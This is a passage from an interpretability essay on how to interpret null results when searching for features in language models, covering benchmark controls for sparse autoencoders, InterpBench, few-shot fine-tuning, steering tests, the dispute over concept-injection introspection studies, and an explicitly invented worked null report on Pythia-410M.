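Dictionary developers usually report benchmark scores, which are easier to get than a detection rate. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by training dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values. These dictionaries performed almost as well as fully trained ones. For example, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of predicting labelled concepts from a few latents. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the model's features, let alone that it would have found a particular one.

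Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked several benchmarks against artificial features. As a negative control, he included features too rare for the dictionaries to represent, since a good benchmark should not score a dictionary higher for features it doesn't track. Benchmarks that predict single features from one or four latents passed this control. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.76 with the true quality of the dictionaries when the dictionaries could represent the features, and at most 0.23 when they could not.

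Two benchmarks that remove latents and measure the effect on a probe did badly. One, Spurious Correlation Removal, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, tracked quality better on the out-of-reach features than on those within reach. Even the successful test hit a ceiling with 16 latents. Its accuracy on features within reach was above 99% for almost every dictionary, though the dictionaries' directions matched the true ones with average cosine similarities of only 0.56 to 0.79.

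### Models with a built-in mechanism

Researchers can also create a control by putting a mechanism into a model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 small transformers whose circuits (the components that together carry out a task) are known. To make most of these, they started with a transformer compiled from a short program, then trained a more natural network to respond to interventions in the same way. The training also penalised the network if altering any component outside the intended circuit changed its output.

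These models also provide negative controls, because researchers know which components play no part in the task. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. The two had performed similarly in an earlier comparison on a few tasks.

However, the artificially trained models had unusually small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. Those methods might detect more in an ordinary model. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because each model performs only one task and has too few features for a meaningful test.

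### Evidence from behaviour

A model's behaviour can provide evidence about a feature without a search of its activations. If a small model succeeds at a task that requires some property, it must compute that property in some form. But it is hard to make sure that the task requires the property. A model could identify sarcastic reviews by their exclamation marks, so a test of sarcasm should use pairs of reviews with the same punctuation and nearly the same words. Success on such a test would still not show whether the model has a single direction for sarcasm.

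Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that has a feature can still fail for other reasons. It may not understand the instructions, or it may represent the property too weakly to change its answer, as the mid-sized Qwen-3 models did with planned nouns. Measuring the probabilities of particular words avoids some of these problems. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared the probabilities that 7- and 13-billion-parameter models gave to words in about 80 million words of text, then grouped the contexts in which one model did better. For example, the larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular speech.

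Such a list could help researchers decide which features to look for, but it doesn't show that the smaller model lacks those features. The method keeps a group of words if the typical difference in probability is more than 0.1. Archaic spellings could therefore appear on the list if the smaller model gives the right spelling a probability of 0.4 and the larger one gives it 0.55, even though the smaller model can clearly predict archaic spelling to some extent.

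### What brief fine-tuning can reveal

If a model fails a task, researchers can train it on a few examples and test it again. Rapid improvement suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. Thirty yes-or-no labels, for example, contain at most 30 bits of information, far too little to specify a complicated rule from scratch. If a model trained on them does well on new cases, most of the rule must have come from its earlier training or its architecture.

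However, the training may have created the feature. In the earlier example of negation, a layer represents the sentiment of an adjective and the presence of "not" along separate directions. Training on a few examples might teach the model to multiply the two. The fine-tuned model would then have a feature for negated sentiment, while the original only represented its two components. Freezing the early layers and training only the later ones doesn't avoid this, because the later layers then act as a large probe and can compute the property themselves.

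A better check is to test whether the direction found for the property after fine-tuning already separates the relevant texts in the original model's activations. If it does, the feature was there before fine-tuning, but if it doesn't, fine-tuning may have created the feature or merely moved it to another direction. Researchers can also fine-tune an early checkpoint of the model on the same 30 examples. If the checkpoint learns just as quickly, the improvement is little evidence of what the final model had learned before fine-tuning.

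Failure to learn from a few examples is also ambiguous, because the examples may have been unrepresentative or the training settings poor. This test therefore needs positive controls too. Researchers could train the model on tasks that depend on features it is known to have but does not normally use in its answers, and count how many of those tasks it learns.

### Steering with a borrowed direction

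Another test is to take a feature's direction from a large model, map it into the small one, and add it to the activations there. If the output changes as expected, the small model's later layers respond to that direction. This does not show that the small model has the feature, because the experiment supplies the direction and the earlier layers may never produce it. A direction for French might also work by raising the scores of French words, which requires no general feature for French.

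The test can fail even when the feature is present. The strength may be too low to have an effect or so high that the output becomes incoherent, and the two models may use the feature at different depths. There is also a problem with the linear map described earlier, which gives a direction for reading a feature. The right direction for writing it can be different. Suppose the small model represents feature $f$ along $(1, 1)$ and feature $g$ along $(0, 1)$, so that

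$$h = f\,(1, 1) + g\,(0, 1)$$

The direction $(1, 0)$ reads $f$ perfectly because its dot product with $h$ is $f$. But adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation raises $f$ by 1 and lowers $g$ by 1, since $(1, 0) = (1, 1) - (0, 1)$. If $g$ is the feature for formal language, the output may become less formal, and a researcher could mistake that change for an effect of $f$ or miss the effect of $f$.

Random directions of the same length and mapped directions for unrelated features are useful comparisons. A more informative check is whether the mapped direction is active on the texts where it should be, with the small model's activations left unchanged.

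### The dispute over introspection

Several studies besides bamdad's have tested whether language models notice concepts injected into their activations. The researchers know which concept they injected and how strongly, and they look for a mechanism in the model that detects it. The dispute over these studies shows how much a null result can depend on what researchers measure.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports, citing Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time, with almost no false reports. To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

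In 2026, an independent researcher tried to reproduce the result with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer that reported an injection and correctly named the concept. None of the 400 trials succeeded. At low injection strengths, the model's answers were coherent but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense.

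If the true success rate had been 20% in every trial, there would have been about 80 successes. There were none, so the experiment rules that rate out. By the rule of three, the rate under these conditions was below 0.75%. But the 400 trials used only two concepts, at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. Even if this model could detect half of all concepts, there would be a one in four chance that it could detect neither of these. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model, and the compression might have disturbed its activations. A good positive control would have been to run the same code on a model that others had found to succeed, such as the coding model that identified some concepts in bamdad's experiment.

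Other researchers have measured how an injection changes the probability of answering "yes", which can reveal effects too small to appear in a sample of answers. If an injection raises the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, a sample of 20 answers still has a 38% chance of containing no "yes". In 2025, Vogel reported that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect injections, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) extended the work to larger models. Llama 3.3 70B distinguished injections from controls with 75.2% accuracy, while its accuracy on control questions stayed near chance. It was much less reliable at identifying the injected concept.

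Godet objected that in small models such shifts might reflect a general bias towards "yes". This is a serious concern because when Llama 3.3 70B's prompt included a document that favoured the idea of introspection, its accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because its false positive rate rose to 97%. However, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes, Godet also found above-chance detection on a task that did not involve answering "yes" or "no", which a bias towards "yes" can't explain.

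A bias could also affect only questions about injected thoughts, and unrelated questions would not reveal it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested for such a bias in open models. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but some evidence of detection remained after the controls.

Some open models probably carry a weak signal that something has changed but often can't identify what. The null result for Llama 3.1 405B doesn't conflict with this, because only coherent reports that named the concept counted. The result is good evidence that the model rarely produces such reports for these two concepts, but it gives little reason to think the model has no internal signal.

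### A worked null report

The following invented report shows what a reader would need to know. Suppose a large model has a latent for insecure code, meaning code with a flaw an attacker could exploit, and researchers want to know whether Pythia-410M has one too.

| Item | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Target | A single latent that is active on insecure code |
| Layers | 8, 12 and 16, out of 24 |
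| Dictionaries | One per layer, each with 65,536 latents, about 61,000 of them alive, and an average of 60 active per token |
| Training text | 500 million tokens of code and prose, with insecure code about once in 20,000 tokens |
| Test text | 2,000 short functions in pairs, with one secure and one insecure version of each |
| Search rule | Choose the best latent on half the pairs, and accept it if its F1 score on the other half is at least 0.8 |
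| Positive controls | 20 other properties of code, matched for frequency and abstraction, that probes can read at these layers; 14 found, 6 missed |
| Negative controls | 20 made-up properties with random labels; 1 found |
| Result | No latent accepted for insecure code |

The training text contains about 25,000 examples of insecure code. Under the threshold rule, a concept this common has a better than even chance of having its own latent, so a small dictionary or unsuitable text does not obviously explain the null result.

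The controls give a detection rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the model has the feature at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.24$$

With only 20 positive controls, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.88, which puts the probability that the feature is present between 0.36 and 0.11. The target may also differ from the controls in some way the researchers overlooked. If there is a 20% chance that a feature for insecure code would take a form the search can't detect, the detection rate falls to 0.56 and the probability that the feature is present rises from 0.24 to 0.32.

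The researchers could add a probe for insecure code, but they chose the existing controls using probes, so they would need new controls to measure the probe's detection rate. They could also test whether the model gives insecure lines a lower probability than secure ones. A lack of preference would be only slight further evidence that the feature is absent, since a model trained on a lot of insecure code might recognise it and still predict it.

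A probability of about one in four or one in three is too high to support the claim that Pythia-410M lacks a feature for insecure code. The results support the narrower claim that the search found 14 of 20 comparable features but no single latent for insecure code in layers 8, 12 and 16.
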